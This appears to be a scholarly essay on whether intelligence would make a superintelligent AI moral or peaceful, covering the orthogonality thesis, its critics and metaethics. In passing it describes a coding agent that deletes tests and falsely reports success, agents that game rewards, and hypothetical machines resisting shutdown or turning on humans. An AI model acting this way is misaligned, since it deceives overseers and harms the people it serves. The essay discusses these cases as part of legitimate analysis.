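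The AI's initial intelligence may also matter. In Pilots C and D, OmegaAI started out about as intelligent as ChatGPT and became superintelligent, and people grew more afraid. In Studies 1b and 2b, it started with very low intelligence, and people already considered it fairly dangerous, presumably because a stupid machine makes mistakes. If so, making it more intelligent would remove the danger of mistakes but introduce a new one.

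Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence has two opposite effects on fear. It makes the machine more capable of doing harm, but it also leads people to expect that the machine will want to avoid harm. The second effect might partly hide the first. In Study 3, participants who expected a larger increase in moral motivation tended to expect less danger, whereas the increase they expected in moral competence made no difference to how much danger they expected. With moral motivation held constant, participants who expected a larger increase in moral competence trusted the agent less. Apparently people see the problem with somebody who understands morality perfectly and doesn't care about it, but they don't expect a highly intelligent machine to be like that.

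### Where the inference might come from

One possible explanation is the halo effect, the tendency to let a good impression of one trait influence judgments of others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers who thought highly of a soldier's intelligence tended to think highly of his physique and character too. A similar effect may have affected Pilot B, where OmegaAI showed its intelligence by helping to find a vaccine, which sounds benevolent as well as clever. Myers and Everett noticed this and described intelligence in more general terms afterwards.

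They argue that a halo effect cannot be the whole explanation. In Study 1b, making the agent more moral raised its perceived intelligence more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality. Perceived moral competence also rose more than perceived moral motivation, and people did not come to see a smarter AI as reliably safer. These findings rule out a halo effect that raises ratings of every trait equally, but not one that is stronger for traits that seem closely related. The halo effect may therefore still explain much of why people infer morality from intelligence.

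Another explanation is that people judge machines by the traits they think go together in people. People spend their lives working out what other people are like, and there is plenty of evidence that they apply the same social expectations to computers. Someone who believes that clever people are usually decent, and knows only that OmegaAI is clever, has nothing but that belief to go on. Myers and Everett think the larger effects for AI count against this explanation, but those effects did not appear consistently.

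Participants may also have inferred morality from the developers' good engineering instead of from the machine's intelligence. They could sensibly have assumed that a company able to build a brilliant machine is competent and would make it safe. But the story attributes the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone, and assumptions about developers can't explain why people expected Tom to become more moral after taking a pill. People may also have noticed that today's more capable AI systems are often better behaved, though if that is true, it owes a lot to the training that companies give them.

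People don't always associate greater intelligence with greater morality. Myers and Everett cite work by Koverola and colleagues (2022), who found that people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when a human acquired it through brain technology. Perhaps people find such an enhancement unnatural and hold that against the person, although Tom's pill seems no more natural. People also attribute morality to machines they don't consider intelligent. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a study in which participants rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities. They rated the AIs low to moderate in mental agency but higher in moral agency. This is hard to explain if people first judge how intelligent a machine is and then infer from that how moral it must be.

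The method also has limits, because participants were reacting to a few paragraphs about an imaginary machine. Knowing nothing else about OmegaAI, they may have assumed that its intelligence was relevant because the researchers mentioned it. The same people might judge differently after using a real system for a month, or after watching it lie. Myers and Everett would like to see experiments in which people play trust games with an AI instead of reading about one. They also tested people in only one country, so the inference could be weaker or absent in places with different ideas about machines or clever people.

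### Why a story is not evidence

Participants in these experiments made the inference from the example of Tom and his pill alone, so people don't need science fiction to believe that intelligence brings morality. Fiction might still make the belief more vivid or give it a particular form, such as a robot that polices the planets.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, argues against relying on such stories because an author decides how a story ends. To predict what superintelligent machines would do, one would want a sample of them or, failing that, a theory of how they work. Fiction provides neither, because writers invent the cases and keep the ones that make good stories. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, calls the data set "not at all representative of the real world". According to LessWrong's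 *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky first used the title phrase in a 2003 talk, and the essay that made it well known dates from October 2007.

*The Day the Earth Stood Still* is good evidence of what its producer, Julian Blaustein, hoped for in 1951, but it is no evidence of what a robot would do. Gort, the film's robot, keeps the peace because Blaustein wanted a film in favour of a strong United Nations. A producer who disliked world government could have given the same robot the same weapons and made it a tyrant.

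Yudkowsky describes a mistake that people make even though hardly any of them think Gort exists: they treat the events of a film as a precedent, as though they had happened once elsewhere and might happen again here. A story also has to choose one outcome, whereas a forecaster can give one outcome a 20% chance and another a 5% chance. Each added detail makes the story more convincing, even though it makes the same events less likely as a prediction. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will be like Gort or like the Terminator has already ignored every possibility that no film has shown.

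The argument applies equally to people who doubt the belief. *Colossus* is no evidence that a peace-keeping machine would enslave humanity, and Williamson's humanoids don't show that a machine ordered to protect people would drug them. Such stories can usefully draw attention to a possibility, but the possibility still needs its own argument. Yudkowsky, who writes fiction himself, sees a different use for fiction. He told John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience".

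### Whether people believe what they read in stories

Psychologists have good evidence that readers pick up claims from fiction, including false ones. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger gave people short stories that mentioned facts in passing, some of them wrong. On a later general knowledge test, readers often gave the wrong answers from the stories and tended to think they had known them beforehand. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) found that a fictional story shifted readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after they read it. Readers may remember a claim but forget that it came from a story.

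These experiments concern plain factual claims. The claim that a superintelligence would be peaceful is broader, more abstract and harder to check, which might make people rely more on stories. Daniel Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that both experts and ordinary citizens draw on fiction through the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People turn to films about the end of the world because history offers very few examples of it, and they do the same for superintelligence, which has no historical examples.

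Many people have seen the films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. It also cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and the first groups films with social media, so it doesn't show how much the films contribute.

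No study seems to have tested whether stories about peace-keeping robots make people more likely to expect a peaceful superintelligence. In the closest research, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) surveyed Americans about "killer robots" and found that people who had watched more films with frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, and people's existing attitudes may well affect which films they choose to watch. Researchers could easily run an experiment by showing *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to one group and an unrelated film to another, then asking both groups some weeks later whether a superintelligent AI would stop a war. Until somebody does this, the idea that such films are a source of the belief is only a plausible guess.

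### The objection that most fictional machines are hostile

Another objection to the guess is that the best-known machines in fiction want to kill people, so audiences who learned from fiction should expect violence from AI rather than peace. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Nick Hilden for his article *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that the Terminator appeared in every article about its work in its early days. Public attitudes to AI also look fairly gloomy. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) that asked people about four hopeful and four fearful stories of what AI might bring. Respondents thought the benefits outweighed the worries for only two of the eight, one of which was the idea that AI could make life easier.

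This is a good reason to doubt that fiction makes most people optimistic, and it fits the low morality ratings that participants gave OmegaAI. But people can draw on one film that suits their argument rather than on all the films they have seen, and someone who already suspects that intelligence brings morality will easily remember Klaatu.

Stories about hostile machines may encourage a version of the same mistake if viewers conclude that an AI is dangerous only when it hates us, and that one without hatred is therefore safe. Myers and Everett think people do reason somewhat like this, since in their data fear depended more on the agent's presumed intentions than on its moral competence. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, however, defends Skynet, the military AI that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films, as a decent introduction to the problem, while conceding that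 the killer androids are not.

Fictional machines also go wrong for reasons other than hatred. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) used a language model to examine 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction and label the reasons why an AI or robot made a bad decision. The labels included misinterpreting instructions (14.8%) and utilitarian calculation, which means harming some people for a greater total good (14.6%). These are a model's labels for selected moments, so they can't be used to work out what proportion of fictional machines are hostile. But they do suggest that many fictional machines fail in the same way as Sheckley's watchbirds, which misunderstood what their makers meant by murder.

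A robot policeman may also appeal to people because it seems to have no ulterior motives, which has little to do with intelligence. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports that people find AI more acceptable when it enforces moral rules than when it makes moral decisions. Asked to explain their answers, 35% of those considering enforcement mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering decisions. An AI has no friends to let off and nothing to gain from a bribe. The President praises a similar quality in Colossus, and Klaatu gives a similar reason for trusting the robots with absolute power.

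The people in that study were much warier of letting an AI decide what is right than of letting it handle enforcement. Of those considering decisions, 52% mentioned that every moral situation is different, compared with 33% of those considering enforcement. A machine that stopped human violence would have to make such decisions constantly, telling attackers from people defending themselves and surgery from stabbings.

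## The orthogonality thesis: what it claims and why

The participants who expected OmegaAI to care more about others once it became more intelligent were assuming a link between intelligence and goals that Bostrom had denied in 2012. His orthogonality thesis is the standard reply to people who expect a superintelligence to be good because it is intelligent. The thesis is weaker than many who cite it think, and several of the best-known objections to it are objections to a stronger claim.

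### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom starts with our habit of assuming that other minds want what we want. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old pulp magazine covers, on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never considered why an alien would find a human woman attractive. Bostrom argues that an AI could be far less like us than the alien, because the alien evolved. The alien would probably want food and avoid injury, and if its species was social, it might resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of that for its own sake, and its only final goal could be to calculate the decimals of pi.

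He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The axes are "orthogonal", meaning at right angles, and possible agents "can freely vary" along them. Each point on the graph stands for a possible agent, so a brilliant agent and a dim one could each have "more or less any final goal".

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not have very complicated goals, because it would lack the memory for them. A goal also has to guide an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal, and that may take some intelligence. An intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid, and could alter its own mind, would not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions are no reason to expect a peaceful machine, since an agent needs no more memory to want people dead than to want them alive.

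Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers think that certain desires are irrational however skilfully a person pursues them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday, although he will mind the agony as much as anybody when Tuesday comes. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that question, but says that such a man could still be brilliant at predicting and planning.

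The same reasoning applies to morality. A machine could plan superbly without being fully rational, so it might not do what is right even if a fully rational being would understand what is right and act on it. Bostrom uses the narrower notion of intelligence because he wants to know what powerful machines would do, and a machine can be powerful whether or not it is fully rational.

### If Hume was wrong about motivation

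The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could believe every moral truth and have no desire to act on any of them. This view would support Bostrom's thesis, but he does not want the thesis to depend on a disputed theory, so he describes three ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong.

The orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral beliefs motivate action. An agent might have some other desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs move it to do. An agent might also become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring moral beliefs. Or the machine might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, so a theory of how beliefs motivate people would not apply to it. This last case supports the thesis only if designers could build such a machine to pursue any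 goal they liked.

Bostrom offers these as possibilities and does not prove any of them. An opponent could reject them all by arguing that high intelligence always brings moral beliefs, that these always override other desires, and that no mind could be alien enough to escape them, but this is a much stronger claim than saying Hume was wrong.

### Skill and goals in a formula

Economists and AI researchers often describe a rational agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected utility. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximises

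Σₛ P(s|a) U(s)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome s. P(s|a) is the probability that s will happen if the agent does a, and U(s), the utility of s, is how much the agent wants that outcome. Suppose an agent wants as few deaths as possible, so that U is minus the number of deaths. It considers mediating a war, and thinks there is a 90% chance that 50 people will die and a 10% chance that the talks will collapse and 550 will die. The expected utility of mediating is 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × (−550) = −100. The agent does the same sum for every other plan it can think of, and carries out the one with the highest result.

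A more intelligent agent carries out this procedure with more accurate probabilities and more plans to choose from. U is a separate input that has to come from a source such as a programmer, a training process or evolution. An agent that gets better at forecasting may learn that talks collapse more often than it thought, but it won't conclude from this that deaths are bad unless it already wanted something that deaths interfere with.

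In an invented example, a machine can respond to a war in four ways, which lead to the following numbers of deaths and units of economic output.

| Plan | Deaths | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mediate the war | 100 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 12 |
| Guarantee a settlement | 10 | 11 |
| Arm both sides | 3,000 | 20 |

A weak planner thinks only of mediating or doing nothing, while a strong planner also thinks of guaranteeing a settlement or arming both sides. If the goal is the fewest deaths, the weak planner mediates and 100 people die, while the strong planner guarantees a settlement and 10 die. If the goal is the most output, the weak planner does nothing and 1,000 people die, while the strong planner arms both sides and 3,000 die. Added skill therefore prevents 90 deaths under the first goal and causes 2,000 more under the second. It also makes the choice of goal more important, because pursuing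 output instead of the fewest deaths leads to 10 times as many deaths with weak planners and 300 times as many with strong ones.

A little concern for people would change the result. Suppose the output planner counted every 300 deaths as a loss of one unit of output. Arming both sides would then be worth 20 − 10 = 10 to it, and the settlement would be worth almost 11, so the strong planner would guarantee the settlement. But U has to include that concern already, because better planning won't add it.

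Skill would have saved lives under both goals if the numbers had been different, for instance if guaranteeing a settlement had produced the most output of the four plans. A defender of the belief could argue that peace usually is the most productive option in real life. But that argument relies on the damage wars do, and it would reassure us only about machines whose goals that damage would hinder.

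### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known illustration of the thesis is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't hate people, but their bodies contain matter that it could turn into paperclips, and they might try to switch it off. Bostrom points out that such a machine might cooperate with humans while that served its goal, then try to destroy them once it expected that to serve the goal better.

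The paperclip maximizer would treat human wars the same way. It might end a war that threatened its steel supply, or start one if factories ran faster in wartime. Someone who only saw it end a war might well conclude, mistakenly, that it valued peace.

Filling the universe with paperclips seems stupid to people because they want other things more. A machine that by hypothesis wants nothing else would have no reason to agree, though people often object that a truly intelligent one would. A more sensible objection is that nobody would give a machine such a goal. Probably nobody would do so on purpose, but modest goals can also cause trouble. Bostrom imagines a machine told to make just 32 paperclips, which keeps using up resources to check that it has made 32. It would stop only if checking meant giving up something it cared about.

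### Whether such machines could exist

Writing U as a separate letter does not prove that anyone could build a highly intelligent machine with any U. Stuart Armstrong tries to supply the missing argument in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes agents that want to be less intelligent and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

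Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to collect as much as possible of any reward signal. A reward signal can represent any measurable goal, so AIXI could pursue practically anything. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent, with unlimited resources, whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. This does not quite prove that such a machine is possible, because there may be no working design to find. But a critic of the thesis would have to claim that, for some goal, a society that desperately wanted to build an efficient machine with that goal would fail even with a million years and huge resources.

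Armstrong next argues that if we can build an AI as intelligent as a human, we can presumably give it any goal that some human has had. Humans have included saints, serial killers and crowds who enjoyed public executions. He then adds goals that people can be forced to pursue. A man with a gun to his head will put his full ability into whatever the gunman wants, and is no less intelligent for it. A designer could build both roles into one machine, with a simple part that measures progress towards a goal and punishes failure, and a clever part that works to avoid the punishment. Armstrong compares this to paid employment, which has led people to organise the logistics of genocides.

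Machines might still change as they passed the human level, so that all superintelligences ended up with much the same goals. Armstrong calls this convergence, and it is close to what believers in a peaceful superintelligence expect. His main objection is that whoever builds a superintelligence has goals too, and will try to keep the machine from drifting away from them. A dictator who heard that very intelligent machines become pacifists, for example, would do everything he could to prevent it. For convergence to be true, every such attempt would have to fail, even with plenty of warning.

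Armstrong also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligence that does nothing except answer questions accurately. An ordinary human-level AI that wants to win a war could ask the Oracle what each plan would lead to and pick the best one. In the formula, the Oracle supplies P and the AI supplies U, and together they amount to a superintelligence that wants to win a war. Anyone who thinks that is impossible has to explain why nobody could build the Oracle. A superintelligence with aims of its own might refuse to answer, or lie, but it is hard to see why the ability to predict would have to come with particular aims.

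For machines that humans could build, Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely, not to have proved it. He says it matters to AI designers in practice mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### Three claims that people confuse

The orthogonality thesis claims only that any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible. People tend to confuse it with the claims that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the systems people build and that good goals are hard to install. The name has added to the confusion, because "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated in statistics.

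A butcher can be a vegetarian. Nothing about the job makes it impossible, but you would be unwise to assume that butchers are vegetarians as often as anyone else. In the same way, intelligence and good goals could go together in most of the machines people build, even though a brilliant and murderous machine is possible. Companies have obvious reasons to want their most capable products to be harmless. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, argues that wisdom is separate from intelligence, but he still grants that smarter systems do better on average at considering long-term consequences and the people affected. (One of his arguments is that the orthogonality thesis is true, which won't persuade anybody who thinks that enough intelligence amounts to wisdom, since they deny the thesis.)

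The orthogonality thesis doesn't cover how hard it is to give an AI good goals, which is an engineering question. Evidence that it is hard has to come from cases like one Chang describes, in which somebody tells a coding agent to clean up a repository (a project's store of code) and the agent deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang calls the case stylised but realistic. It suggests that people find it hard to say what they want, which would be a problem even if intelligence and good goals usually went together.

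The thesis therefore refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be peaceful. Someone could still argue that it will probably be peaceful, but they would need evidence.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar complaint from the other side in a 2016 reply to a list of Yudkowsky's claims about dangerous AI. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He wanted Yudkowsky to claim instead that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because many governments would build such machines on purpose. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter. By the same standard, optimists can't take much comfort from the fact that a superintelligence would not be automatically nasty.

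The confusion also affects an objection by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023) quotes. Aaronson says that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis cannot believe that education and knowledge make people morally better. He may have a point if the practical version is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in real life, but the claim about possibility does not imply this. A father who loves his children and learns that lead paint is poisonous will strip the paint from their bedroom. The knowledge improves his behavior because he already cares about them, and someone who wanted to poison children could use the same knowledge to harm them.

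Knowledge can have larger effects when the goal itself refers to something the agent has to find out. *A Testable Approach to AI Value Alignment* imagines a superintelligence that arrives in the 1800s, adopts the values of the time and permits slavery, and asks whether that would count as success. If there is a moral truth to discover, a machine with the goal of doing whatever is really right might instead conclude that slavery should be abolished, and two such machines might well agree. The essay is correct that the thesis allows this. But somebody has to give the machines that goal, because a paperclip maximizer that learned the same moral truth would still try to make paperclips.

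### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a more serious challenge in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the usual argument for AI risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each.

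Müller and Cannon argue that a machine would need general intelligence like ours to escape human control, including the ability to step back from a task and consider the wider situation. But they find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Humans sometimes decide that their goals are bad and change them, and they ask why a machine that exceeds us in everything else would be unable to do the same. If it can't, they doubt that it could be dangerous in the way people fear, since a program that only plays chess has no information about the world beyond the board.

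Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent Go program. People who worry about AI expect the program to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and to work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They apparently do not expect it to think "Stabbing the human hurts them, and should thus be avoided". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the program one sort of thought and not the other.

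The line is less arbitrary than it looks, because the thought about stabbing combines a prediction with a judgment about what to do. The program could predict that stabbing hurts, but it doesn't follow that stabbing should be avoided unless the program gives some weight to pain. The program could also understand that humans draw this conclusion, and use that to predict what they will do.

A machine can reflect on its goals and still keep them. A father offered a pill that would make him happier but indifferent to his children would probably refuse it, however long he thought about it, because he would judge the pill by what he cares about now. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that considered becoming a peacemaker would expect the change to result in fewer paperclips. Müller and Cannon's own comparison also supports this. A foot soldier, they say, looks for ways to carry out his orders, whereas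 a general keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes, and may give up a battle to win the war. The general thinks much more broadly than the soldier, but she still wants to win the war.

So "intelligence" seems able to have the same meaning in both premises. Skill at prediction and planning in nearly every field is broad enough to make a machine dangerous, but we can't infer the machine's goals from that skill alone. Müller and Cannon anticipate roughly this reply, that a machine might recognize what is right without being motivated to do it, and they answer that this claim would need its own argument. That is reasonable, because many philosophers doubt that such a machine is possible.

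Their objection is strongest for machines that, like people, have many vague and conflicting goals. When people reflect on such goals, they often settle the conflict in a way they could not have predicted. A machine that learned its goals from human examples might be similar, and might become kinder by thinking about them. It might also reach conclusions that we would hate. Müller and Cannon do not advocate human extinction, but they say that there are some arguments that it would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them.

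### Goals that are neither independent nor fixed

Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that goals and intelligence are "oblique", meaning that they are related but neither fully determines the other. She distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis, both taken from Yudkowsky. The weak version is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong version adds that there is "no extra difficulty or complication" in making an intelligent agent pursue a particular goal, apart from the difficulty of computing the goal itself. Taylor thinks the strong version is false and has some doubts about the weak one. She also rejects the opposite idea, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

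One of her arguments is about consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. Very intelligent agents will tend to get rid of preferences like these, and stupid agents cannot avoid having some, so intelligence does affect what an agent wants. But it only makes the agent's preferences consistent with each other. An agent can consistently want more paperclips or fewer deaths, and a general who always prefers more territory to less is consistent too.

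Taylor also argues that behaviour does not clearly separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. A man who goes out without an umbrella may think it won't rain, or he may not mind getting wet. In the formula, if an agent doubles the probability of an outcome and halves that outcome's utility, the product stays the same. We therefore shouldn't assume that every real mind has a separate part corresponding to U, and human brains almost certainly don't. But this gives us no reason to expect kindness, because the agent acts the same way whichever explanation is right.

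Her argument from concepts is more troubling. An agent's goals use its concepts, and its concepts change as it learns. A mind that understood physics far better than we do might no longer divide the world into paperclips and other things, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate the old goal into the new concepts. The same could happen to a machine built to prevent violence, because "violence" and "person" are human concepts, and a superintelligence might replace them with others that seem more natural to it. This failure would differ from that of Sheckley's watchbirds, which kept their definition of murder but applied it too widely.

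Taylor also expects thinking to change values in other ways. She says that people who have thought a great deal about ethics are more likely than others to accept some very counterintuitive conclusions, such as that it would be better to torture one person than to let an enormous number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. If she is right, a superintelligence may not keep the values it starts with, but we have no reason to assume that it will move towards the values we would like.

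### Values that come with the knowledge

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence cannot work without values. Animals evolved preferences because they had to stay alive. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter tastes will spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. As animals became more intelligent, their preferences multiplied and became more refined, but never merged into a single utility function.

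Heylighen thinks that these preferences solve a problem that a pure planner could not. A chess game has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives around 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities. An intelligent agent has to ignore nearly everything, and it uses its values to decide what is relevant. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would need to consider every possible obstacle, including hurricanes, termites and nesting birds, and would never finish planning.

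Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing, which contains people's values along with their knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly use a word like "wrong", because that is what people write. A very intelligent model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory will not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible suggestion. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such systems.

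He is right that a planner needs shortcuts. But chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without examining every possible game. They estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win, and those estimates involve no concern for anybody. A paperclip maximizer could similarly estimate what leads to paperclips without listing every possible obstacle.

Heylighen's argument about language models is better, but it supports a correlation in the machines people are building now and does not show that other pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible. The correlation would come from the training text, so it would depend on what that text contains and how the model uses it. Heylighen thinks the text is highly unlikely to include plans for murder, but people have written crime novels, military manuals and speeches in favour of war, and a model that has learned to continue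 those can produce more of them.

Like Rafizadeh, Heylighen blames evolution for the human drive to dominate, and he thinks AI is safer because natural selection did not shape it. He may be right, but then human intelligence developed alongside a drive to dominate, which counts against the hope that values that develop with intelligence will be peaceful.

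## From moral knowledge to moral action

Müller and Cannon think the claim that a machine could recognise what is right without being moved to do it needs an argument. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether this is possible for anyone. If it is impossible, the first two premises of the moral argument look much stronger: that a superintelligence would know violence is wrong, and that this knowledge would stop it from using violence.

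### Socrates, Kant and Gewirth

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. Everyone wants what is good for them, so a person who picks the worse of two options must have misjudged them, much as people misjudge the size of distant objects. His remedy is skill at measuring, which a superintelligence would presumably have. But his argument is about people who already want a good life and only need to learn how to get one, so it doesn't cover a machine whose goal is to make paperclips.

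Immanuel Kant, writing in 1785, tried to derive moral duty from reason alone, without relying on any such desire. He considered a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the plan works only because other people don't follow it. Kant concluded that a rational being could not consistently will that everyone act this way. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that if Kant and his modern defender Christine Korsgaard are right, and intelligence requires coherence, "then we are guaranteed to have ethical superintelligences". He does not rely on this argument, because Allan Gibbard has replied to Korsgaard that a thoroughly coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible, seems perfectly conceivable. Kant's borrower need not be confused either, since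 he correctly predicts that most people keep their promises and takes advantage of it.

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) is perhaps the most careful attempt to derive morality from consistency. Gewirth starts with any agent that acts for a purpose, and argues roughly as follows.

1. The agent considers its purpose worth pursuing.
2. It cannot pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so it must consider these necessary.
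3. It must therefore claim a right to them, because otherwise it would have to accept that others may take them away.
4. It can base this claim only on being an agent with purposes. Other agents have purposes too, so it must grant them the same right or contradict itself.

If this argument works, a paperclip maximizer that killed people for their atoms would be making a logical mistake. Critics often attack step 3. The machine needs electricity and will resist anybody who tries to cut it off, but it can do that without thinking anybody owes it electricity. Since it has claimed no right for itself, consistency does not force it to grant one to others. It can therefore kill people without contradiction, even if it agrees that they need their lives as much as it needs its power supply.

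### The modern argument

More recent versions of the argument usually rely on moral truth instead of consistency. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* sets out one version in six steps. It assumes that there are moral facts. It then argues that intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, and therefore more true moral beliefs, and that believing something is wrong gives an agent a good reason, and a motive, not to do it. It concludes that a superintelligence will probably have final goals that fit its moral beliefs, and so will probably be moral.

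The argument assumes moral realism, the view that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, torturing children for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. The step from belief to motive depends on moral internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is always moved, or always has a reason, to do it. Conditional internalism limits this claim to people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. Externalists deny any such necessary connection. They think someone can sincerely judge that she ought to give to charity and feel no inclination to do it.

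The argument needs both realism and internalism. If only realism is true, the machine might discover that killing is wrong and not care. If only internalism is true, the machine would act on its moral judgments, but no independent truth would make those judgments resemble ours, so it might sincerely judge that it has a duty to make paperclips.

*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers on both views. Among specialists in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what morality is, 65.35% accept or lean towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41.18% favour internalism and 44.80% externalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would accept both realism and internalism (0.6535 × 0.4118). The true share is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely to be externalists.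 Specialists can also be wrong about moral realism, and Stuart Armstrong leaves it out of *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* partly because nobody can currently settle the dispute empirically.

The argument also assumes there are moral truths that a superintelligence could discover. Dung credits this version, with all three assumptions, to the mathematician Olle Häggström, who doesn't seem to have been convinced by it. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) discusses moral realism as one of four challenges to the orthogonality thesis and related ideas, and describes the resulting criticisms as "far from conclusive". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defended the usual argument for AI risk against Müller and Cannon.

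Believers can also point to history. In a summary of his paper with the same title, Dung mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Intelligence may have helped the others see through Nazi ideology. But many scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and had little choice about opposing Hitler. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

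### What internalism does not rule out

Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning, and might write the best ethics papers and give the best advice. He denies that this ability would change what it wants. It would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, and would nearly always keep them, just as the father refuses a pill that would make him indifferent to his children.

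There are exceptions. Bostrom mentions that an agent might give itself the final goal of honouring its commitments, so that others would trust it enough to make deals. It might also want from the start to become compassionate, and so have a reason to change. Neither exception comes from discovering a moral truth.

People sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung has two explanations for why machines might not. One is that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This explanation isn't very convincing, because people also care about their religion or their country for its own sake, and they do revise those attachments.

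His other explanation is better. Developers train most leading AI systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to get as much reward as possible and someone else decides what earns a reward. A system can become excellent at getting almost any reward developers choose, provided the reward isn't too rare for the system to learn from. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles forever instead of playing properly. Their skill at collecting points never led them to evaluate whether the points were worth having.

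However, Dung thinks it is an open question whether developers could train a superintelligence's wide range of abilities with just any reward. It is also less clear what would count as the final goal of a system trained in other ways.

He then grants strong internalism, although the conditional version would make his argument easier, since a superintelligence might not be psychologically normal or might have other motives that outweigh its moral ones. He considers the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well and is completely unmoved by it. She might be a professor of moral philosophy who always knows what one ought to do and never feels any inclination to do it.

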